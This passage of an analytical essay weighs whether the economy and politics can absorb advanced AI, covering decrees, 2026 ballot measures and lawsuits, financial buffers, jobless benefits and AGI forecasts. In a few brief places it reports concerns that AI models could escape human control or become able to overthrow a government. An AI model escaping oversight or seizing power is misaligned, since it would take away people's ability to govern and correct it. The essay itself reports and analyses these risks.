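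Chancellor Heinrich Brüning used many of the decrees to cut spending and raise taxes without parliament's support. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà et al., 2021) found that the Nazi vote was higher where these measures hit harder, by 2 to 5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in austerity. Germany is an extreme case, because it also had armed party militias and had recently lost a war, but it shows how managing a crisis by decree can strengthen those who want to end democracy.

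Emergency powers are sometimes necessary. A decree that closes the banks for a week and expires unless parliament extends it can give legislators time to act. Decrees are more worrying when they have no end date, cover matters that have little to do with the emergency, or impose measures that the legislature has refused to pass.

American AI policy has had a mild version of that last problem. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He was pursuing part of what the Senate had rejected, but judges still decide whether the state laws stand.

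### Reading the politics of 2026

Americans have become wary of AI. *Rising Anti-AI Sentiment Ignites Violent Attacks Against Tech Leaders, Local Officials* (2026) cites polls in which 26 percent viewed AI favourably, 46 percent viewed it negatively, and nearly 40 percent thought data centres were bad for the environment. Krištopaitytė puts the share who worry about AI at 52 percent. If 46 percent of American adults dislike AI, that is more than 100 million people, of whom only a tiny fraction have turned to violence. Polls like these are therefore of little use for predicting violence, though they are useful for predicting elections.

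Most of the opposition has been expressed through voting. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

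These votes are strong evidence that people have a lawful way to oppose projects, because they used it and won. The votes could still contribute to disorder. If developers can't build where they planned, some will struggle to repay loans, and if state or federal officials override the results, voters may conclude that winning was pointless. How officials treat these votes in 2027 will therefore be a better indicator of disorder than the results.

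The midterm elections took place on schedule the same day, and the Democrats won. Voters were able to punish the party in power, as elections are supposed to allow. But a Republican president now faces a stronger opposition in Congress, so the two parties will have to agree on most new AI laws. If they can't, pressure to govern by executive order will grow. Funke and colleagues found that weaker governments go through more political crises, which suggests that this is a real risk, although their data come mostly from parliamentary systems.

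Opponents have also gone to court, with conflicting demands. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Two months earlier, chatbot subscribers had sued several of the same companies for illegally agreeing to slow down, the Associated Press reported. Both groups' decision to sue is a good sign. A court order to halt development would be a harder test, because the companies would lose a great deal of money by obeying and the government might want them to continue. Lawsuits can also take years, and a ruling may satisfy no one if the technology has moved on by then.

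President Trump's position on AI has shifted several times. In September he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. By early November he had told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

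A president who changes position in response to new information may act before a crisis. But companies, states and other countries can't prepare for a policy that changes from month to month, and a task force can't replace a law. On balance, this looks more like the slow-then-sudden pattern than steady preparation.

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). Employees who are willing to speak make a secret seizure of power harder, since a plotter would have to hide it from them. But both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones. If they keep those models for internal use, a few people will have the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Holding back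 a dangerous model may still be the right decision, but it makes outside inspection more important.

Chinese officials have started to describe the risks in similar terms. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest such language in a Chinese publication that authoritative. China's planning agency also promised to speed up AI legislation. If both governments fear losing control of AI, they have a shared interest in limits that each can check. But the same fear could persuade each that it must build advanced AI first. An essay is easy to publish, so an agreement on inspections or on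 reporting accidents would be much better evidence of cooperation.

### Political indicators that separate the two paths

The most useful political indicators track how people and officials behave after they lose, because almost everyone respects elections and courts when they win.

| Indicator | On an orderly path | On a disorderly path | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defied court rulings | Officials and companies appeal but obey | Either openly ignores a final ruling | No ruling yet in the suit to halt AI development, filed on 12 November 2026 |
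| Rule by decree | Decrees are few, short and subject to a vote | Decrees outnumber laws and have no end date | A 2025 US executive order directs legal challenges to state AI laws |
| Political violence | Rare attacks that leaders on all sides condemn | Repeated lethal attacks, or officials who resign out of fear | Scattered arson and shootings without a coordinated campaign (Lubrano) |
| Delayed or disputed elections | Votes take place on time and losers concede | A government postpones a vote or refuses to leave | The US midterms took place on schedule |
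| Seizure of company assets | The state buys shares or pays compensation under a law | The state takes models or data centres and ignores the courts | The US government took about 10 percent of Intel in 2025, by agreement |
| Bipartisan laws passed in ordinary time | Both parties pass AI laws before a crisis | Legislators act only after a disaster, or not at all | In 2025 the US House passed a law against sexual deepfakes by 409 votes to 2 |

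Governments rarely defy a final court ruling. Doing so would be very strong evidence of disorder, but it would come late. Growing delays in carrying out rulings are an earlier sign. Cases unrelated to AI are also relevant, because a government that has ignored judges on immigration or trade is more likely to ignore them on data centres.

The number of decrees a president issues is best compared with the same country's past, because some constitutions give presidents much more power to issue them than others. The subject of a decree also matters, because a routine order on how government departments buy software adds as much to the count as an order that takes control of a private company's models.

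The number of local officials who resign or decline to run again because of threats may be a more informative indicator of political violence than the number of attacks. One shooting can frighten hundreds of councillors, and a council can't settle disputes lawfully if nobody dares to join it. No one publishes this count for data-centre disputes, but local government associations could collect it in a yearly survey.

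Bipartisan laws are the only item in the table that gives early evidence of order. The deepfake law is modest evidence, because hardly anyone defends sexual deepfakes. A law on who pays when AI displaces workers, or on who may inspect the most powerful models, would be much stronger evidence, because legislators would have to agree on something that takes money or power from one side. The same law would also be stronger evidence that a country can manage the transition if it passed while unemployment was 4 percent than if it passed during a panic.

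## What absorbs a shock, and when it fails

A buffer can either absorb a loss or give people time to recover from one. Bank capital absorbs losses, because a bank's shareholders pay for bad loans before its depositors do. A central-bank loan or a pause in mortgage payments only gives time, because the borrower still owes the money. Time is enough if the shock is temporary, but if AI permanently lowers what a worker can earn or what a data centre is worth, someone eventually has to bear the loss.

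| Buffer | What it can absorb | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Loan losses up to the amount of capital | The bank usually cuts lending long before its capital runs out |
| Deposit insurance | Fear among customers with up to $250,000 at a US bank | Larger deposits, and money in investment funds |
| Central-bank lending | Almost any shortage of cash in the country's own currency | It can't turn a bad loan into a good one |
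| Interest-rate cuts | Part of borrowers' costs; the Fed could cut by 3.9 points before reaching zero | High inflation makes cuts risky |
| Unemployment insurance | Less than half of a typical American worker's lost pay, for up to 26 weeks in most states | Long spells, high earners and most new graduates |
| Direct payments | As much lost income as the legislature will pay for | They need a new law and usually more public debt |
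| Debt forbearance (a pause in payments) | Several months of missed payments | The debt remains |

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and $10 billion of capital, and its regulator wants it to keep at least $7 billion. If 5 percent of its borrowers default and it recovers 40 percent of what they owe, it loses $3 billion. It is still solvent, but it has only the $7 billion its regulator wants it to keep, so it will probably turn new borrowers away. About 17 percent of its borrowers would have to default to wipe out its capital.

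### 2020: replacing lost income

US unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to 14.8 percent in April, the highest rate since monthly records began in 1948. Even so, the share of household debt in arrears fell from 4.6 percent at the end of March to 3.6 percent at the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

Congress had replaced the lost income. In late March it added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July, opened them to self-employed people, and sent most adults $1,200. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates during the Pandemic* (2020) that 76 percent of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had lost in pay.

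Forbearance dealt with much of the rest. Congress let people with federally backed mortgages pause their payments for up to a year, and many private lenders offered similar terms. *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (Cherry, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) estimated that more than 60 million borrowers skipped about $70 billion of payments. Lenders generally had to report these loans as up to date, so part of the fall in arrears came from the reporting rules.

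This worked well partly because most job losses were temporary. In April 2020, 78 percent of unemployed people said they were on temporary layoff. Unemployment fell back below 7 percent by the end of the year, and most borrowers could start paying again.

Forbearance would do much less for someone whose old job no longer exists. Suppose a household earns $7,500 a month and spends $2,000, or 27 percent, on its mortgage. One partner loses a job to AI and finds one that pays less, so the household's income falls to $4,500. If it pauses payments for a year, it will still owe the $24,000 it skipped, and when payments resume they will take 44 percent of its income. To get back to 27 percent, the payment would have to fall to $1,200. The lender could stretch the loan over more years, cut the interest rate or write off part of the debt, but the last two would cost the lender money.

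Income support can work for a permanent loss of income, but the government has to pay for it differently. Replacing $40,000 a year for 5 million people costs $100 billion over six months, which the US government could borrow. If the loss is permanent, the cost is $200 billion every year, or roughly 0.6 percent of GDP. A country that AI is making richer can afford this if its government can tax some of the gains.

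### 2022: buying time for pension funds

British pension funds have to pay pensions decades from now. By 2022, many had borrowed money to buy long-term government bonds, so that the value of their investments would rise and fall with the cost of those pensions. On 23 September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and the yield on 30-year bonds rose from under 4 percent to about 5 percent within days.

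A 30-year bond that pays 4 percent a year loses about 15 percent of its price when yields rise from 4 to 5 percent. A fund that holds three times its capital in these bonds therefore loses almost half its capital. Lenders demanded more collateral, the funds sold bonds to raise cash, and their sales pushed yields up further.

On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term bonds a day until 14 October. The 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of the £65 billion its first offer allowed, and had sold everything at a profit by mid-January. It was raising interest rates to fight inflation during the same period. A central bank can therefore stop forced sales while still fighting inflation, if it buys briefly and sells soon afterwards.

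The pension funds were short of cash but not insolvent. Higher yields had made their future pensions cheaper to provide, and nobody seriously expected the government to default. Within a month, ministers also dropped most of the tax cuts that had set off the crisis.

A rescue of AI lenders might not have these advantages. Suppose a fund owes $85 million and holds data-centre loans that would fetch $80 million in a panic. If the loans will eventually repay $95 million, a central-bank loan can keep the fund going until it can repay everyone. But if the data centres have become obsolete and the loans are worth only $80 million, the fund is $5 million short however much the central bank lends it. Officials may have to decide within days, before anyone knows which is the case.

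### Why the buffers are weaker in late 2026

The Federal Reserve is raising interest rates. Nearly all its officials expected a quarter-point rise in December, and two floated a half-point rise (Rugaber 2026, *Fed minutes*). Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, had run at an annual rate of about 3.5 percent over three months, against a target of 2 percent. A "vast majority" of officials worried that inflation could persist even if the effect of data-centre construction on prices faded.

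The Fed's main rate is 3.9 percent, which is too low for cuts as large as the 4.75 points of 2001 or the roughly 5 points of 2007–2008. The Fed could still cut if a crash reduced spending and inflation, and each rate increase before then would give it a little more room to do so. A shock that destroys jobs while prices keep rising would be harder to handle. Lower rates also help displaced workers less than other people. Refinancing a $300,000 mortgage from 7 to 5 percent saves almost $400 a month, but banks rarely refinance a mortgage for someone who has just lost a job.

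Governments also have less room to borrow in an emergency. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, found government bond yields near two-decade highs in several advanced economies and warned that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to shocks. The ECB called cuts in government deficits "overdue". At an interest rate of 5 percent, borrowing 10 percent of GDP for an emergency costs 0.5 percent of GDP a year. It would have cost under 0.1 percent at the yields of less than 1 percent on ten-year US bonds for most of 2020. Investors' reaction to a borrowing plan can also start a crisis, as it did in Britain in 2022.

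Markets' behaviour this autumn was somewhat reassuring. The Bank of England reported that hedge funds' sales had helped push up French government bond yields, but that the effects on other markets were limited and British government bonds still traded normally.

The usual rescue tools also don't reach much of the lending behind the AI boom, because many of the lenders are not banks and cannot normally borrow from the central bank. The Fed can lend to them in "unusual and exigent circumstances" with the Treasury's approval, as it did in 2020. But it would have to design a programme during the crisis, possibly without knowing which funds hold the bad loans.

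### Benefits for job losses that last

Unemployment insurance works best when people find new jobs quickly. If 30 percent of unemployed people find work each month, 12 percent are still looking after six months, when benefits run out in most states. If the monthly rate halves to 15 percent, 38 percent are still looking after six months and 14 percent after a year.

The US Extended Benefits programme automatically adds 13 or 20 weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high and rising. Under one of its tests, the unemployment rate must be at least 6.5 percent and at least 1.1 times its level in one of the previous two years. If unemployment rises from 4 to 8 percent and stays there, the state fails the second condition after two years and the extra weeks end, so a rule like this suits a recession but not a lasting loss of jobs.

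Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats proposed stronger unemployment insurance in the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), in October 2026. States would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and could no longer make people wait a week before they qualify. The federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent.

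National unemployment has reached that threshold in only four downturns since 1948. AI could keep unemployment at 7 percent for years without triggering the full 52 weeks.

The bill would also protect well-paid workers less than other workers. Benefits would replace at least 75 percent of earnings, but a state could cap them at two-thirds of its average wage. If the average is $1,500 a week, the cap is $1,000. Someone who earned $180,000 a year, or about $3,460 a week, would get 29 percent of their former pay. Defaults by well-paid households matter most in Citrini's scenario.

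Many of the other AI jobs bills in Congress focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping job losses would also require policies beyond unemployment insurance. Litan (2026), in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, sets out the costs of a separate insurance scheme for AI-related disruption. Wyden's bill would be a clear improvement for a deep recession, but it is still a proposal and has no Republican sponsor.

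### The IMF's advice and Rajan's doubts

Barhoumi and colleagues advise governments to prepare for both fast and slow adoption of AI. If income moves from workers to owners, higher corporate taxes would replace only part of the lost revenue, because companies can move their profits abroad. They favour taxing shareholders' own income more effectively and targeting economic rents, which are profits above what investors need to make a project worthwhile. They advise against a simple "robot tax" and expect the revenue problem to be worst in countries that import most of their AI.

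For workers, it recommends help finding jobs, retraining, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who move to a worse-paid job. If someone who earned $80,000 takes a job at $50,000, insurance that covers half the gap pays $15,000 a year. It also recommends income support that depends less on having had a job and can expand quickly, with a universal basic income as an option only for the more extreme cases. Workshop participants doubted that retraining would be reliable, since AI may also shrink the occupations people retrain for.

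The note gives central banks less definite advice. It recommends that they plan for several scenarios, because unemployment may become a poor guide to inflation when machines do more of the work. Its more specific recommendations for supervision are to collect data on lenders' exposure to AI, test how lenders would cope with falling collateral values, and consider emergency loans to the most important non-banks.

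Raghuram Rajan argues in Chicago Booth that governments have struggled to help workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, and that they would find it hard to tell whether someone lost a job because of AI, a weak economy or poor performance. They could avoid this problem by paying generous benefits to everyone who is unemployed, but employers would then have to offer higher wages to attract workers and might create fewer jobs.

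The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for better support for people who lose a job "for any reason". Evidence from 2020 supports this general approach: later research by Ganong, Noel and others found that the extra $600 a week reduced job-finding only slightly. But that supplement was temporary and jobs were scarce, so Rajan's concern is stronger for permanent benefits in an economy that still has many vacancies. Wage insurance avoids part of the problem because people must take a job to receive it.

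Rajan also points out a conflict between protecting workers and protecting lenders. If a few AI companies earn enormous profits, governments will probably tax or regulate them, but the companies need those profits to repay their debts. Predictable taxes, settled before the borrowing grows much further, would therefore be safer than a sudden levy after lenders have counted on the full profit.

### Do expected rescues encourage borrowing?

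A promise to rescue lenders can make a bad investment attractive, a problem that economists call moral hazard. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million. It has an 80 percent chance of being worth $115 million and a 20 percent chance of being worth $30 million, so on average it is worth $98 million and nobody should build it. Its owner puts in $10 million and borrows $90 million. Leaving out ordinary interest, the two cases are:

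| | Lenders expect no rescue | Lenders expect a full rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment they demand | $105 million | $90 million |
| Owner's profit on average | A loss of $2 million | A gain of $10 million |
| Taxpayers' cost on average | Nothing | $12 million |

The owner builds only if lenders expect a rescue, and the owner's profit comes from taxpayers. Past rescues make that expectation reasonable. In March 2023, US officials protected every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, although most exceeded the insured limit.

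The usual reply is that refusing all rescues would punish many people who never took the risk, such as employees whose firms could no longer borrow. Investors know this, so they would not believe a government that promised never to step in. It is better to set the terms of a rescue in advance. Barhoumi and colleagues would give non-banks access to emergency loans only if they were already supervised, accepted conditions on the loans, and held enough capital to take losses first.

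Britain did something similar, but only after the 2022 rescue. Regulators told pension funds' bond managers to hold enough capital to survive a 2.5-point rise in yields. A fund that owns only 30-year bonds paying 4 percent can therefore hold at most about three times its capital in bonds.

Moral hazard is a strong objection to protecting the shareholders and lenders of AI companies, who chose the risk and earned a return for it. The objection is much weaker when the support goes to laid-off workers, since hardly anyone chooses a job such as accounting because unemployment benefits are generous.

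### Indicators of readiness

These indicators measure how much damage a shock would do, so they are useful even when nothing seems wrong.

| Indicator | On an orderly path | On a disorderly path | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to pay benefits | Most people get their first payment within three weeks, even in a surge | Payments take months and people miss rent or loan payments | The US standard is 87 percent of first payments within 14 or 21 days; many states missed it badly in 2020 |
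| Fiscal room | Governments can borrow for an emergency without a jump in yields | Emergency borrowing itself frightens investors | Yields near two-decade highs in several advanced economies |
| Stress tests with AI scenarios | Regulators test banks and non-banks together and act on the results | Tests leave out AI, or cover only banks | One under way in Britain; Fed staff are studying scenarios |
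| Data on non-bank lenders | Supervisors know who lent to whom and who can withdraw money | They find out as funds fail | Private deals still make total AI debt hard to measure |

Benefit offices need to show that they can handle a surge, because their speed in a quiet month is a poor guide to their speed in a crisis. In spring 2020, new US unemployment claims rose from fewer than 300,000 a week to about 6 million. A state could rehearse by running test claims through its computers at several times the normal volume.

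Interest payments as a share of tax revenue are a better measure of fiscal room than debt alone. The US government spent nearly a fifth of its revenue on interest in the 2025 fiscal year. That share would rise if AI reduced revenue from taxes on wages, even without new borrowing.

The most relevant stress test is the Bank of England's exercise on private markets, which include private credit. It assumes a severe five-year global recession with interest rates at 7 percent, a 35 percent fall in British shares and several AI-related shocks, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *英國央行將對私人市場開展壓力測試*. Combining a recession with high rates is valuable because the Fed's standard recession scenario has usually had rates falling. The 46 participants include Apollo, Blackstone and KKR, and banks that lend to such firms. But the final report is not due until 2027, according to The Business Times'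 *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026), and the Bank will publish only combined results, so investors won't learn which firms are weak.

Officials are also starting to look at AI directly. In October, Claims Journal reported that the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (*Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In November, Fed chair Kevin Warsh said that staff had begun to evaluate AI scenarios (Rugaber, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, 2026). Such tests and scenarios help absorb a shock only if officials use them to demand more capital or prepare emergency loans.

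Data on non-bank lenders are probably the easiest of the four to improve, since the funds already know what they own and owe. Supervisors could test themselves by trying to list, within a day, every lender that would lose money if one large AI lab stopped paying its bills.

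## How likely each path is

Hardly anyone has published a probability that the transition to advanced AI will be disorderly. Most published estimates cover something related, such as when AI will reach a certain level of ability, whether a recession will start, or how far share prices might fall. Each of these can happen without disorder, so the estimates don't tell us how likely a disorderly transition is.

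The record since 1948 shows how much the events differ. The last column uses *1 − (1 − yearly rate)⁵*.

| Event | How often | Chance in a five-year period |
|---|---|---|
| A US recession begins | 12 times from 1948 to 2025 | 57% |
| US shares fall by 20 percent or more | About 12 times from 1948 to 2025 | 57% |
| US unemployment reaches 8.5 percent | 4 times from 1948 to 2025 | 23% |
| A typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis | One year in 43 | 11% |

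Someone who expects a recession within five years is therefore expecting roughly what usually happens.

Forecasting markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event occurs, need the same care. If a recession contract costs 30 cents, traders put the chance at about 30 percent. But only two of the 12 recessions, those of 2007–2009 and 2020, needed large emergency rescues. If that share held, a 30 percent chance of recession would mean a 5 percent chance of a recession with rescues. A contract on high unemployment is closer to the question, but it still doesn't cover whether benefits arrive and courts keep working.

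Estimates of AI's abilities are even less direct evidence of how likely each path is. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a 1 in 3 chance that AI could be powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if developers don't slow down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. His estimate covers only whether AI could do this, not how likely it is to happen.

People also seem to be better at forecasting the technology than its effects. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, forecast what AI would be like by 2026. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by two of his critics, calls the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but notes that he has conceded that his predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong.

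### A worked example

An observer can break the question into four steps: how fast AI advances, how fast it spreads, how much debt depends on one outcome, and whether the buffers hold. A simple version for the next five years is

*P(disorder) = [a × s × j + (1 − a × s) × d] × f*

The first part in the brackets is the path where AI succeeds, advancing and spreading so fast that people lose jobs faster than they are rehired. The second is the path where AI disappoints, earning less than lenders counted on. Either shock leads to disorder only if the buffers fail. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and each row changes one assumption while keeping the others at their example values.

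| Assumption | Example value | Range tried | Resulting chance of disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: AI matches human experts at most office work by 2030 | 60% | 30–90% | 13–16% |
| *s*: if so, firms quickly use it for much of that work | 30% | 10–60% | 13–18% |
| *j*: if both happen, job losses outrun rehiring | 70% | 30–90% | 12–16% |
| *d*: otherwise, returns disappoint and enough debt depends on them to cause a severe credit shock | 30% | 10–60% | 8–25% |
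| *f*: buffers fail after either shock | 40% | 10–70% | 4–26% |

With the example values, the chance of disorder is 15 percent. The buffers affect this figure most because they matter on both routes, and debt has the second-largest effect. The speed of AI progress, which people argue about most, has little effect here because faster progress makes mass job loss more likely but disappointed lenders less likely, and the two effects largely cancel out.

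That result depends on the buffers handling both shocks equally well, which they probably don't. Banks have plenty of capital, while unemployment insurance was designed for short spells without work. Suppose instead that buffers fail after 90 percent of job-loss shocks and 30 percent of credit shocks. Someone who sets *a* at 90 percent and *s* at 60 percent gets a 38 percent chance of disorder. Someone who sets them at 30 and 10 percent gets 11 percent, nearly all from debt. So AI timelines matter a great deal if governments are unprepared for lasting job loss, and much less otherwise.

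The formula leaves out the possibility that both shocks hit at once, or that cyberattacks or a struggle over control of AI cause disorder without either of them. These omissions make the example too optimistic. The formula also leaves out new safeguards that governments might introduce, which has the opposite effect.

### The case for order

The best argument for an orderly transition is that AI will spread slowly even if it improves quickly. Arvind Narayanan expects its transformative effects to take decades, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference. He and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, published an essay with the same title in April 2025. They divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: developers improve a model, companies build products with it, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws change. Each stage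 has its own speed limit, and better models do little to speed up the last one. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology.

The two also distinguish between having access to AI and using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

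Those figures are old, but newer ones mostly fit them. Generative AI's share of American working hours, 6.3 percent in mid-2026, has been growing by roughly 30 percent a year. At that rate it would reach half of all working hours around 2034. That would be faster than the spread of electricity but slow enough for most schools, firms and legislatures to respond. The true share may be higher, because the surveys can miss agents that work unattended.

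Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that are easier to check: AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals had a large lead in spring 2025, and the forecasting prediction now holds only just. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. This counts against the prediction but doesn't settle the matter, because a donation isn't clearly against the donor's interests. Both predictions concern what AI can do, so the argument about slow adoption could still hold even if both failed.

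Slow adoption protects jobs much better than it protects against attacks. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They want governments to invest in society's defences through ordinary lawmaking, and warn that governments that don't may have to take more drastic measures later. By the criteria used here, such measures would be a step towards disorder. They also accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

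A second, weaker argument for order is that societies have eventually absorbed past upheavals. Makrehchi's examples include the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population, and the Columbian Exchange, in which diseases from Europe killed most of the people in the Americas. If those count as absorbed, the fact that societies absorb upheavals is almost no evidence that the transition to advanced AI will be orderly.

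A third argument is that there may be more time than many people in the industry think. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). The dispute is about whether AI can speed up AI research on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, with each improvement making the next one easier. Erdil sees too little evidence for such a loop and puts its chance over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent. This is only moderately reassuring, because in April 2025 Erdil expected full automation in 2045 or later (Metacast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, 2025), so the date has moved at least five years closer in 19 months. Erdil also agrees with Kokotajlo that society needs a plan and doesn't have one.

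### The case for disorder

The case for disorder starts with the speed of progress in 2026. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) points out that AI went from winning a gold medal in a school mathematics contest in 2025 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host, expects similarly fast progress in AI research because developers can test whether an idea improves a model without needing a new theory. He cites the evaluation organisation METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, mostly because of AI.

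Several prominent people now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it could arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). By AGI, Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*. Shane Legg, another co-founder, gives "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

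| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
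| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | 10–20% within three years |

These are personal judgments about different thresholds, so averaging them would be meaningless. Legg, Hassabis and Erdil all work for companies that gain from excitement about AI, but Erdil's estimates are much more cautious.

The record of such forecasts favours the shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, as things they expected in six months took between six and 18. Eighteen months is a short test, and forecasters who were right about benchmarks may still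 be wrong about AGI. Even so, an observer should probably set *a* higher than most forecasters did a year ago.

But even if research is automated soon, ordinary office work may not be. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models can't learn on the job as people do. Someone who expects fast progress could therefore still choose a low value for *s*, at least until models overcome this limit.

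The other reason to expect disorder is that institutions are slow. Private companies may release several generations of models before the experts drafting rules for autonomous weapons finish their two years of work. The Bank of England won't report on its test of private markets until 2027. But Congress passed a huge relief package in March 2020, within weeks of the first shutdowns, so governments can evidently act fast when millions of people lose their income at once. They are much less reliable when losses build up gradually and fall on a minority, as they have for young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

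### What economists and forecasters expect

The most detailed forecasts of AI's economic effects come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who spent about eight hours on the survey on average. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the American economy both unconditionally and assuming rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability, though firms may still be slow to use it.

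The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and slow progress 39 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13 percent. The table shows the economists' median forecasts. The unemployment forecast for the rapid scenario is as reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

| | Recent level | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, rapid progress |
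|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

The fall in labor force participation matters more than the 6 percent unemployment rate. Together, the unemployment and participation forecasts for 2030 imply that about 58 percent of adults would have jobs in the economists' general forecast and 55.5 percent under rapid progress. Among roughly 270 million adults, the difference is 6 to 7 million people, most of whom would not count as unemployed. Spread over five years, this loss would be serious but probably manageable, and far smaller than the unemployment of 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of in 2025.

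The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges and found about a 14 percent chance that, under rapid progress, fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labour force by 2050. Participation that low has no precedent in modern American records. Some respondents mentioned unrest as a possible drag on growth, but the researchers didn't ask how likely it was.

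The survey has two main weaknesses. It ended before most of the advances of 2026, so its 14 percent estimate for rapid progress is probably too low. Also, only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed it. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to correct for this, but people who spend eight hours on a survey about AI may still differ from those who don't.

Its most useful finding is that experts' disagreement about the long run was mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it would arrive. The worked example similarly suggests that better evidence on adoption, debt and buffers would settle more than another estimate of when AGI will arrive.

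### What past technology booms can and cannot show

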